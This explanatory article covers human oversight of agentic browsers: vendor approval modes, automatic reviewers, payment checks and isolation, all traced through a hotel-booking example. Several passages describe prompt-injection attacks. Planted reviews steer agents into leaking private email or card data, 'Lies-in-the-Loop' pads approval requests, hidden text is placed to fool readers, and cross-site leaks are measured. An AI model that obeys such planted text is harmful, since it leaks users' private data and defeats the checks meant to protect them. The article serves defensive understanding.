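# Human Oversight in Agentic Browsers: From Supervised Sandboxes to Autonomous Action

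## How an agentic browser acts, and where a person can step in

An agentic browser is a web browser or browser extension in which an AI model acts on websites for the user. Earlier browser chatbots could summarise a page or answer questions about it. An agentic browser also clicks, types, moves between sites and submits forms, often inside accounts where the user is already logged in. Several appeared in 2025, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, and Google has added similar abilities to Chrome. Human oversight of such a browser means any arrangement that lets a person limit, check, stop or correct what the agent does. Products differ considerably in how much oversight they require.

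Most of the difficulties arise in a task as ordinary as booking a hotel. A user asks the browser to find a hotel in Lisbon for two nights at under $200 a night, look up their loyalty number in their email, and book it.

### The loop

The agent handles this errand in a loop, whose stages *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) calls observe, think and act. The software gives the model a view of the current page, the model picks an action, and the software carries it out. The loop repeats with a view of the resulting page until the model reports that it has finished or stops to ask something. The view can be a screenshot, in which case the model answers with coordinates to click. The software can instead reduce the page to a numbered list of buttons, links and fields, and the model answers with a number.

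The model decides for itself how to reach the goal and adjusts to what it finds, instead of following a fixed script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent by this freedom. For example, the agent tries another site if the first hotel is full, or searches again if the loyalty number isn't in the first email. The user therefore can't know in advance everything the agent will open or press, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) concludes that permissions set beforehand can never be a complete solution.

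The model's view is also partial. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the information an agent needs may be off screen, delayed or out of date. If the page shifts after the agent looks at it but before it clicks, the agent can choose the right button and still click the wrong one.

Broken into steps, the hotel errand looks like this:

| Step | Kind of step | Can the user undo it? |
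|---|---|---|
| Read hotel listings and reviews | Reads text that strangers wrote | Nothing to undo |
| Search the mailbox for the loyalty number | Reads private data | Nothing to undo, but the model now holds private data |
| Type name, email address and loyalty number into the booking form | Discloses data | No, once the site has the data |
| Press the button that books and pays | Spends money | Only if the rate is refundable |
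| Read the confirmation page | Reads | Nothing to undo |

Reading and disclosing are less distinct than they appear in the table, because a web address can carry data. If someone tricks an agent that has seen the mailbox into writing the loyalty number into an address, the agent could disclose the number just by opening the page.

### Why the logins matter

The mailbox search works only because the browser already holds the user's email login. Without the logins, the agent could still compare hotels, but it couldn't finish the errand. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) observe in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in some of these products the agent in effect "becomes" the user.

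The same access makes the agent dangerous. Browser security relies on the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site reading or altering a page from another, so that a user can keep a bank open in one tab and a dubious site in the next. An agent that can read and act on both sites can carry data between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that if text on the dubious site can steer the agent, the separation between the sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to steering. Security engineers have long called a program with a lot of authority a "confused deputy" when a party with less authority tricks it into misusing that authority.

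Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an agent to two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The hotel errand involves all three, because the agent reads reviews, has access to the mailbox and makes the booking. In such cases, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs human approval or some other reliable check. In its travel assistant example, Meta asks for human confirmation of any action such as a reservation or a deposit. But the rule deals only with the worst consequences of hostile text, and Meta states that it does not cover the agent's own mistakes.

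### Mistakes and attacks

Mistakes and hostile text require different kinds of checking. An agent can misclick, misread a date, or lose track of an instruction. Chen and colleagues single out forgotten constraints. For example, an agent told to draft something but not send it may forget the second part after dozens of steps and carry on. In the hotel errand, it might book the wrong weekend or mistake a pre-tax price for the full price. Mistakes can happen on any errand because they don't require an attacker. Many are also easy to see, such as the wrong weekend on the booking form. A forgotten price limit is harder to notice because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing, so the user has to remember having set it.

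Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a page, email or document to turn the agent against the user's wishes. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together as text, and cannot reliably tell which to obey. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example close to the hotel errand, in which a comment or review on a travel listing pushes the agent towards the wrong listing or, worse, into giving up the user's credit card details. A more careful attacker would write something that looks like part of the job. For example, a review might include a note to booking assistants that member prices require the full text of the loyalty email in the "special requests" box. Irshad and colleagues list places on a page where such a line can be hidden from human readers, such as screen-reader labels and fully transparent text.

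An attack requires someone to have planted text on a page that the agent reads, so most tasks should not encounter one. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen significant adoption of the technique by attackers, but that may be changing. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) examines how common planted instructions are on real webpages, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports from Google and the security firm Forcepoint of real cases on the open web.

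Checking an agent's actions is less useful against attacks, which are rare and disguised, than against ordinary mistakes. A user who looks over twenty bookings learns a fair amount about the mistakes this agent tends to make, but even if all twenty are clean, she learns almost nothing about the planted review in the twenty-first. An attacker can also target the person doing the checking. If the browser describes the pending action in the model's own words, or in labels copied from the page, the attacker may have shaped the text the user relies on. Irshad and colleagues describe "Lies-in-the-Loop" attacks, which pad an approval request with harmless text and push the dangerous part out of view. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, presents Google's confirmations as guardrails against "both model mistakes and adversarial input". That is a reasonable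 aim, but adversarial input is much harder to catch with the same dialog because, unlike a misclick, it can be designed to mislead the user.

### The points of intervention

The user or the browser's maker can first intervene before the agent starts, by limiting which sites, accounts and actions it may use. For the hotel errand, the user might allow one travel site and the mailbox but rule out payment. The agent would then have to stop at the booking button, whether or not anyone was watching. These limits tend to loosen with use. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens the boundary, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow it again.

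The next chance to step in is plan approval, where the user approves the intended sites and steps once and the agent then works within them. Anthropic built this into its coding tool because users sometimes stop paying attention to a long run of separate requests, and it reports that people most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. Here the user would see something like "search this travel site, find the loyalty number, book the cheapest room under $200" and could correct a misunderstood request before the agent acted. But the agent writes the plan before it reads any listings, so the plan can't include the name of the hotel, the final price or the planted review. The plan helps with later problems only if something holds the agent to it.

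Once the agent is running, the browser can show a confirmation prompt, which pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses a proposed action. Asking before every action would interrupt the hotel errand at each click and each field, perhaps thirty times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving each action as impossible once agents carry out longer and more complex chains. According to Irshad and colleagues, deployed agentic browsers have converged on asking only before irreversible operations. Such a browser asks about consequential actions, meaning those that are costly or impossible to undo, such as paying, sending, deleting or granting access. The errand would then stop at the booking button, where the browser could also let the user make the last click. Whether the browser asks now depends on how it classifies each action. If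 it treats typing a loyalty number into a form as routine, it discloses the number without asking, and it might do the same with the whole email in the "special requests" box.

Watching instead requires continuous attention. The user follows the agent live and can stop it or take over. Some products require this on sensitive sites, and OpenAI compares it to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The hotel errand continues unless the user interrupts it, and the agent may press the booking button a moment after it fills in the last field.

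An automatic reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a human. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's coding agent, which reviews actions that would cross the boundary of the agent's protected environment. For the hotel, the reviewer would compare the booking with the request and alert the user only if the two did not match. Wang and colleagues object that this is circular, since text that fools the agent may fool the reviewer too. In Parker's account of Chrome, Google addresses this problem by showing the reviewer only a description of the proposed action and none of the raw web content. The reviewer then has less information and may be unable to tell that a planted review influenced the choice of hotel. Wang and colleagues also report that none of the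 21 deployed systems they examined used a model to check actions against the user's request, which is hard to reconcile with Parker's description, months earlier, of such a check.

In inspection afterwards, the user reads the agent's log or the hotel's confirmation email once the agent has finished. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a common pattern, in which the agent acts first and a person reviews the result before committing to it or continuing. This works for a draft, but if the agent has booked a non-refundable room, the user finds the error too late. The user may still learn what to forbid next time.

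At the far end there is no oversight, and the user just receives a booking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, places browser agents at the top two of its five levels of autonomy, with limited opportunities to intervene mid-task. A browser can also reach this point without anyone changing a setting. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person approves everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configured level.

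### Isolation and attention

All of these arrangements except the limits set beforehand require a person or a model to judge what the agent is doing. How much damage the agent could do is a separate matter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes one setting for what the agent can technically reach and another for when it must ask for approval. A user can limit Codex to reading files and let it work without ever asking. A user can also remove every restriction and every approval at once, which OpenAI labels dangerous and does not recommend.

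The distinction carries over to browsers, although the things at risk are accounts more than files. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach, such as a remote machine or a session without the user's logins. An agent in a logged-out session can search for hotels with nobody watching. It cannot open the user's mailbox, so a planted review can probably do no worse than spoil the shortlist. An agent in the user's everyday browser, with the user watching every step, can finish the errand, but it can also reach the mailbox, the bank and the employer's systems, including when the user glances at a phone for a few seconds.

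### Misses, false alarms and their costs

The miss rate of a reviewer, human or automatic, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks or stops to ask about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users run the hotel errand 100 times at 30 actions each, and that 10 of the 3,000 actions are dangerous, such as entering a wrong date, booking a room over the limit or pasting an email into a form. A reviewer that stops 8 of the 10 has a miss rate of 20%. If it also stops 299 of the 2,990 harmless actions, its false alarm rate is 10%. Even at that rate, users face 307 interruptions, of which only 8, or about one in 38, are for dangerous actions.

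Confirmation prompts can miss a dangerous action in two ways. The software may fail to flag it, or the person may approve it despite the prompt. If the software fails to flag a share *g* of dangerous actions, and the person approves a share *h* of those it does flag, the overall miss rate is *g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*. For example, if the software fails to flag 10% and the person approves 30% of the rest, the miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. Prompting before every action reduces *g* to zero, which makes the miss rate equal to *h*, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 100%.

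*h* is not constant, because approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar prompts, would push it up. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. *Agent Reliability Profiles* suggests measuring this by slipping faulty proposals in among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the reviewers notice. The count should separate mistakes from attacks, because an attacker looks for whatever gets through, and reviewers who are good at catching wrong dates may still miss an attack.

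False alarms also interrupt the user and delay the task. If the request arrives while the user is at lunch, the agent waits, and someone else may book the hotel room. A reviewer that blocks an action when it could have asked the user can end the task altogether, leaving the user to do it by hand or give up. Anthropic concedes that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Users who tire of the prompts may also turn them off, which ends the false alarms but lets through every action that should have been flagged, unless another safeguard catches it.

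## What the browser makers say their agents will ask about

Whether an agent stops before booking a hotel depends first on a rule its maker wrote. The makers publish these rules in help pages and launch posts and revise them often, so any comparison of their products needs dates. Between early August and mid-November 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for its browser agent and lifted a ban on permanent deletion. In the same period, OpenAI shut down the browser in which it had required users to watch the agent on sensitive sites.

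### The three modes of Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read, click and type in the user's Chrome browser, with the user's existing logins. The 12 November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes: Manual, Auto and Skip.

In Manual mode, what the user approves depends on which side panel she has. In the older "classic" panel, Claude first writes a plan that names the websites it wants to use and the approach it will take. The user can approve the plan or send it back for changes. Once she approves it, Claude works within the plan on its own, but asks before using any other site and before some sensitive steps, such as downloading a file. The newer panel runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer, multi-step work, and has no plan. Claude may ask a question or two before it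 starts, and then requests approval before each action.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* of 2 August gave both descriptions of Manual without mentioning the panels, so a reader couldn't tell whether the user would approve one plan or every click. Each description now applies to its own panel. But even in the newer panel, "each action" overstates how often the user must approve, because every prompt lets her allow the action this time only, allow everything on the website, or deny the action. If she allows everything on the travel site and the mailbox, she will see few further prompts on the hotel errand and will in effect be approving sites rather than actions. Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, likewise describes the alternative to automatic checking as approving "one site at a time".

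Dropping the plan looks like a loss, because the plan let users judge the overall strategy before the agent acted. Users who want it back can choose "Switch back to classic" from the panel's menu, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

In Auto, Claude keeps working while an automatic reviewer checks each action for problems such as data leaving the user's accounts or signs of prompt injection. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude returns to asking about every step. The guide doesn't give the number of blocks, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, this happens after three in a row or twenty in a session, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to stay close or go back to Manual when the work involves money, important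 files or messages sent in their name.

In Skip, Claude doesn't pause to ask and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic recommends it only to users who completely trust everything involved in the task. Few browser errands meet that condition. The hotel errand doesn't, because it starts with reading reviews written by strangers.

### Rules that apply in every mode

Two lists apply whichever mode the user chooses. The first contains actions that always need explicit permission:

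- changing permission settings
- granting authorisations
- entering potentially sensitive information into a website
- permanently deleting emails, files or messages

The second contains actions that Anthropic prohibits outright. Claude may not make purchases or other financial transactions, execute trades, give investment advice, create accounts, handle sensitive card or identity data, download files from untrusted sources, modify system files, or carry out instructions it finds in emails or web content.

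Taken literally, the first list contradicts the description of Skip, since Claude cannot both never pause and always pause before deleting something. Most likely, Skip removes the routine prompts and the automatic reviewer, but the model is still supposed to stop for the listed actions. If so, a user in Skip relies on the agent to recognise a listed action, with no second check if it fails.

On some websites Claude needs approval for every action. The user can allow a single action, decline it, or choose "Always allow actions on this site". Even after the last choice, Claude still asks about downloads, sensitive information and authorisations. The user can see her approved sites on Anthropic's settings page and revoke them one by one, which partly addresses Wang and colleagues' complaint that such permissions only ever widen, though she has to think of doing it. In a company, an administrator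 can also restrict Claude to approved sites or block particular ones, whatever the user has allowed.

Sending a message is on neither list. This is surprising because a sent email is hard to take back and email is an obvious way to get data out of an account. Anthropic's own example of prompt injection, in *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, is a hidden instruction that makes Claude forward the user's emails to an attacker. In Auto, the automatic reviewer might be the only check on that action. Claude would have to ask only if it counted forwarding an email as entering sensitive information into a website, and the guide doesn't settle that.

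For the hotel errand in Auto, the user could expect Claude to read the listings and search her mailbox without asking. It should stop at the booking form if it treats her name, email address and loyalty number as sensitive. Under the guide, it should also stop at the booking button and go no further.

### Can Claude buy the room?

Anthropic's other documents differ from the guide, which prohibits purchases outright. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, from August 2026, says Claude asks before irreversible or costly actions such as making a purchase. The product page, as it stood on 26 November, tells users that purchases, financial actions and anything they can't undo "wait for you". That could mean that Claude asks and then buys, or that it leaves the last click to the user.

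The difference affects what the user sees. If Claude may not buy, she presses the button herself on the hotel's page, where she can see the dates and price. If Claude may buy after asking, she could decide from a prompt describing the purchase, and a planted review may have influenced that description. The guide is more detailed, which is a reason to trust it over a launch post. But the product page was online two weeks after that version of the guide, so a careful user should be ready for Claude to behave either way.

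The documents also differ on which actions the automatic reviewer checks. According to the guide, it reviews every action. The August post describes it as checking before "anything consequential", such as submitting a form, sending a message or downloading a file. If the narrower version is right, other software first classifies actions as consequential or routine, and any action wrongly classified as routine never reaches the reviewer. Anthropic's post on general availability lists navigating to a new website among the actions under review, which matters because a web address can carry data.

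### How automatic review became the default

Anthropic left most decisions to the user when it first released Claude in Chrome as a pilot in 2025. The old names of two modes, "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking", reflect how simple the choice was. The guide of 2 August 2026 already listed the three current modes but did not specify a default.

Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code first, announcing on 7 August that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August unless the user had set something else. The browser extension followed the same month. When Anthropic made it generally available to all paid plans, it wrote that Claude would now automatically approve actions it judged safe, using the same mechanism as Claude Code, and that users could switch this off. By 30 August, the guide listed Auto as the default in the Cowork side panel. On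 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators would get an email before their default changed.

A user who prefers Manual has to choose it once, and the panel keeps that choice for later sessions. Users who never open the menu get automatic review. Anthropic justifies the change with tests in which its reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did, but it ran those tests on coding work and says the data are specific to Claude Code. Approving a shell command is quite different from approving a hotel booking, which most people can understand. The evidence is therefore weaker for the browser than for Claude Code, where Anthropic first made the change.

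Usage limits may also have affected users' choices. In August the guide warned that Auto consumed more of a user's limit than the other modes because of its extra checking. That gave people a small reason to prefer Skip, which does no checking. The November version omits the warning. Anthropic had already stopped charging Claude Code users on these plans for the reviewer's overhead.

Anthropic loosened its rule on deletion in the same period. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* of 30 August listed permanent deletion as prohibited. By 12 November Anthropic had moved it to the list of actions that need permission. The change makes the product more useful, since Anthropic advertises it for jobs such as clearing out promotional email. Protection now depends on whether Claude recognises a deletion as permanent and whether the user reads what will be deleted before approving it.

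### OpenAI's Watch Mode and what replaced it

OpenAI's earlier products treated actions differently according to risk. Its 2025 ChatGPT agent asked permission before consequential actions. It required "active supervision" for critical tasks such as sending an email and refused high-risk tasks such as bank transfers, as ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* reported at launch.

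OpenAI's browser ChatGPT Atlas, released in October 2025, had similar controls. Its agent paused for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. On sensitive sites it went into Watch Mode, which OpenAI described in November 2025. The browser warned the user that the site was sensitive, and the agent paused if she moved to another tab.

Software can only partly enforce Watch Mode's requirement that the user watch the agent. It can detect which tab is in front, so the agent could not work through a bank account while the user wrote an email in another tab. But she could leave the bank's tab open and read her phone, because software cannot detect where she is looking. Watch Mode also required her attention for as long as the agent was on the site, which removes much of the reason for delegating the task.

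OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026 after merging it with ChatGPT and Codex into a desktop application. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available, but the page still describes watch mode in the present tense.

A ChatGPT user can now choose between a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, and the desktop app's own browser. ChatGPT can also work in her regular Chrome, including sites where she is already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. OpenAI doesn't list Watch Mode among the controls for any of these. A task in the cloud browser can continue after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone, and pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. Claude in Chrome also keeps working when the user switches tabs, and can notify her when it wants permission. Both companies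 still let users watch the agent work, but neither seems to require it.

### Approving sites and approving actions

For the cloud browser, OpenAI separates permission to use a website from permission to do something consequential there. As of 28 November 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists three settings for website access. Under "Always ask", the default, ChatGPT asks the user for access to each new site. Under "Auto approve", ChatGPT reviews the site's address and asks only if it seems unsafe. "Always allow" lets ChatGPT open every website, and OpenAI advises against it. The user can also allow or block individual sites, which overrides the general setting.

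Even on a site the user has allowed, ChatGPT should ask for confirmation in the chat before an action that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. OpenAI's examples are confirming a booking and making a payment, so in the hotel errand ChatGPT should stop at the booking button under any website setting. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes the same arrangement, with "Always ask" as the default and separate confirmation for consequential actions.

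OpenAI's "Auto approve" setting controls whether the agent may visit a site, while Anthropic's similarly named "Automatically approve" controls whether it may take an action. If the planted review is on a travel site that the user has already allowed, and contains an instruction to enter the full loyalty email in the "special requests" box, OpenAI's website check won't stop the agent, because it never leaves the site. The confirmation for consequential actions would help only if ChatGPT classed typing into that box as hard to reverse. It is hard to reverse, since the user can't get the email back, but it doesn't resemble the bookings and payments that OpenAI gives as examples. Anthropic's guide explicitly names sensitive information, which leaves less to interpretation.

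In the July 2026 version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the cloud browser did not accept credentials or complete payments, and tasks stopped if a site required either. Now ChatGPT pauses at a sign-in page and, after a separate review model checks the request for signs of phishing, shows the user a secure form. The password goes to the remote browser without passing through the model, but the session stays signed in for later tasks until it expires. Claude in Chrome made a similar change for deletion, which it used to prohibit and now asks the user about.

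In both ways of browsing from the desktop, the agent also asks mainly about sites. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* (July 2026), ChatGPT asks before using a new website unless the user has already allowed that site or chosen a looser setting. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* (June 2026) describes the same default for work in the user's own Chrome. The user can allow a site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. The extension bases the prompt on the host, such as example.com, so the prompt may well not show any data the agent has put in the rest of the address.

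A user can turn off all of the extension's website prompts with a setting that OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", but Codex must still ask each time before it reads browser history, with no "always allow" option. OpenAI explains that history can contain internal addresses and search terms, and that misleading page content makes Codex more likely to copy them somewhere they shouldn't go.

ChatGPT can also work without the browser. If the user has connected her email account as an app, ChatGPT may search it through that connection, where different permissions apply. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a prompt that the user can answer with "Allow low-risk actions". This approves the current action and future low-risk ones on the same account, but riskier actions may still need confirmation or be refused. ChatGPT chooses whether to use the app or the browser, so two runs of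 the hotel errand could produce different prompts.

### Paying by fingerprint

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets the company's personal agents, called dots, pay for things online, on 13 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that the first users are a limited group of adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

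The user saves a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, she sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card, and she approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token that substitutes for the card number. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* describes the token as valid for a single use. Neither the agent nor the shop gets the real card details. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed, which could help in a dispute. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares the security check to the one in Meta's shopping agent, Muse.

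This is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation in a chat. An agent misled by a planted review might skip a question it was supposed to ask, but it can't supply the user's fingerprint, and it has no card number to use instead. The scan shows that the user was there, but not that she noticed the wrong weekend, and people who unlock a phone dozens of times a day may well touch the sensor without reading. The safeguard covers only payments through the Wallet, so if the agent is signed in to a shop that already stores her card, it might be able to use the shop's own "buy" button without a scan.

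OpenAI plans to let users set rules in advance, covering spending limits, product categories and time periods. Perez explains in *ChatGPT's new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that agents could then handle pre-approved purchases more autonomously. Business Today writes as if users could already set spending limits, but this is probably a mistake, since Hindustan Times states that these controls are not part of the initial rollout and Perez also describes them as a future feature. Once they arrive, a user could allow hotel bookings up to $200 a night for a week and not be asked again before receiving the confirmation email. The limit would apply even if the agent lost track of it, but it would not prevent the agent from booking a non-refundable room in the wrong city for less than $200.

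### Google, Microsoft and the shops

Google's auto browse in Chrome works without the user watching and stops before it buys or posts anything. On the hotel errand, it works much like OpenAI's cloud browser, acting alone until it reaches the booking button. Google includes posts because they can embarrass someone or reveal something without costing any money.

Microsoft's Edge instead asks the user when a site seems unrelated to the task. This helps when an agent has strayed from the task or followed an injected link to an unrelated site. It works less well when an attacker makes a page look relevant. If the task is booking a hotel, a page called something like "member rate verification" looks related, and the travel site that carries the planted review really is related.

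The following table sets out the products whose makers give the most detail.

| Product and date of the rules | Default | Always needs approval | Forbidden outright | What the user can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Auto in the Cowork side panel | Changing permissions, granting authorisations, entering sensitive information, permanent deletion | Purchases and trades, creating accounts, card and ID data, system files, instructions found in web content | Routine prompts and, in Skip, the automatic reviewer |
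| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Asks before each new website | Bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | No fixed list, though ChatGPT may restrict an action | Website prompts |
| Codex Chrome extension, June 2026 | Asks before each new website | Reading browser history | No fixed list | Website prompts |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Asks before each payment | Every purchase | No fixed list | Nothing at launch |

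Shops have started to make rules too. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, requires an agent to get the buyer's permission before placing an order. The agent's maker must meet this requirement whatever mode the user has chosen, so an agent in a mode like Skip would break the rule if it ordered without asking. But a shop receives only the order and usually can't tell whether a person agreed to it. A record like the Wallet's could supply that evidence if the payment system passed it on. Delta, United Airlines and Amazon ban agents from buying anything on their sites, according to Engadget.

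### Is anyone screening by risk?

Wang and colleagues surveyed approval designs in May 2026 and found no production use of risk-adaptive screening, in which the system judges each action's risk and adjusts its response to match. They also found no model that checks actions against the user's request.

Both findings were out of date by the end of 2026. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude in Chrome checks proposed actions against the user's original request and blocks those that don't match, a safeguard the survey had found missing. For coding tools, the survey may have been slightly out of date even in May, because Anthropic later analysed Claude Code sessions from May and June that had run in auto mode.

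Whether these agents use risk-adaptive screening is less clear, because it depends on how strictly the term is defined. OpenAI's "Allow low-risk actions" clearly fits, since the system sorts actions by risk and treats the groups differently, although it applies to connected apps and not to web pages. Anthropic's Auto allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, asking the user when needed, which counts if two levels are enough. A stricter definition might require more caution as the stakes rise, for example by tolerating a small mismatch on a free reservation but none on a prepaid room. Neither company describes such a system or tells users where it draws the line between low and high risk.

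The new defaults also fit the high autonomy ratings that *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gave browser agents, because automatic review means people step in less often during a task. Whether that makes the agent less safe depends on how good the automatic reviewer is compared with the person it replaces.

### Who enforces the rule

Help pages are good evidence of what makers intend. They show, for instance, that Anthropic no longer wants its agent to refuse every permanent deletion, and that OpenAI wants its agent to ask before a payment. They are much weaker evidence of what an agent will do on a given task, because the rules differ in how makers can enforce them.

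Ordinary software can enforce some of these rules. A browser can compare a website's host with a blocklist, and a phone can refuse to release a payment without a fingerprint. Other rules depend on a model's judgment. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to request confirmation" before consequential actions, so ChatGPT has to recognise such an action first. The clearest case is Anthropic's ban on carrying out instructions found in emails or web content. Models can't reliably recognise such instructions, so Claude can't reliably obey the ban. Anthropic's page lists it beside the ban on creating accounts, as if the two were equally firm.

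These help pages give no figures for how many dangerous actions the software fails to flag, or how many flagged ones users approve anyway. Anthropic urges users to read each request closely, and OpenAI tells them to check addresses, sign-in previews and confirmation requests. Both companies are asking for attention from users who handed over the task so they could do something else.

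## What isolation can do in place of asking

A browser can also limit an agent without asking the user anything. If the agent can't reach the mailbox, the user doesn't have to notice a prompt about it. Even if a planted review persuades the agent, the agent can't use a login that the browser doesn't hold.

Engineers developed sandboxes mainly to protect a computer from the programs running on it. But when a browser agent books the wrong room or forwards a private email, the damage is in an account on someone else's server, which the agent reached through an ordinary login, and the user's computer is unharmed.

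### Separate machines, profiles and sessions

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, usually on a remote server, with its own files and browser. Google DeepMind's Project Mariner, a research prototype that Google discontinued in May 2026, could run its browsing agent on such machines, and OpenAI's cloud browser also runs remotely. An agent there can't open documents on the user's laptop, install anything on it, or use the cookies in her browser, which websites use to recognise that she has already signed in. It therefore can't do tasks that need a local file or an existing login. But if the user signs in on the remote machine, as OpenAI now allows, the agent can do as much in that account as it could from her laptop.

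Anthropic has a partial way around this for code. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the cloud version of Claude Code keeps the user's credentials outside the sandbox. A separate program holds them and attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is sending code to the permitted place. Most websites don't offer access this narrow. A mailbox login, for example, normally covers reading, sending and deleting.

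A separate browser profile keeps its own cookies, history and bookmarks on the same computer. OpenAI added profiles to *ChatGPT Atlas* in March 2026, according to the release notes, so that people could keep work, school and personal accounts apart. Someone could use such a profile to give an agent access to only one travel account. The agent then couldn't use her bank or mailbox logins, though it could still misuse the travel account. It also couldn't do any errand that needs a second account until she added that account to the profile.

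Atlas also had a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that in this mode the agent used no existing cookies and wasn't signed in to any account without the user's specific approval. The agent could still read a planted review and type into a form whatever the user had told it, but it couldn't do anything that required being signed in as the user.

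In every mode, the Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other apps. At launch, OpenAI also said the agent could not access saved passwords or autofill data, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. These limits mostly protect the computer and the stored passwords. They do little to protect a mailbox where the user is already signed in, because the agent needs no password there.

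Logged-out mode ended when OpenAI shut Atlas down. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists "account login support" among the improvements in the replacement, so OpenAI evidently expects people to want their agents signed in.

### The hotel errand with fewer logins

An agent logged in to all of the user's accounts can complete the booking form, but it can also leak the loyalty email. A logged-out agent can do neither, so it returns a shortlist, and the user looks up her loyalty number, fills in the form and pays.

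A better option than either for this errand is for the user to spend a minute finding her loyalty number, copy it into her request, and sign the agent in to the travel site only. The agent can then get as far as the booking button. A leak could expose her name, the number and whatever the travel site stores about her, but not her mailbox.

That works because the errand needs only one fact from the mailbox. If she asks the agent to clear out her promotional email, it has to work inside the mailbox and can't start without the login.

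### The missing boundary

In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reported leaks in several agentic browsers and traced them to the lack of anything like the same-origin policy around the agent. The firm divides the system into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, including its working memory; the model operator's servers; the websites the user visits, each a separate zone; and the rest of the internet.

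Every tool the agent uses moves data between these zones. Reading a page brings outside text into the conversation. Opening a logged-in account brings in private data, which may also go to the model company's servers. Each request the agent sends carries data out, and data can also flow back into the user's accounts or browsing history. These transfers are a normal part of the agent's work, but they become dangerous when one conversation combines text that can steer the agent, private data and a way to send that data out. Meta's Rule of Two warns about a similar combination.

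After the agent reads pages from two sites, the conversation contains both as plain text, and nothing checks which site a sentence came from before the agent types it into the other site.

The vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so Trail of Bits didn't name the products, and readers can't tell which vendors have fixed what. Roesner and Kohlbrenner named the seven browsers they tested in January and February 2026. They carried out a cross-site theft against Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude's extension and Comet met the preconditions for such a theft, if an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security, but their agents could do less.

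Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often data crosses from one site to another. In their main test, an agent handled private information on one mock website, then did a routine job on another that contained planted instructions. Their results for Atlas add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. They saw no leaks in this set-up once they removed the planted text. Leaks don't always need an attacker. When the researchers embedded one site's page inside another's and asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page into a text box, it copied the embedded site's data across every time.

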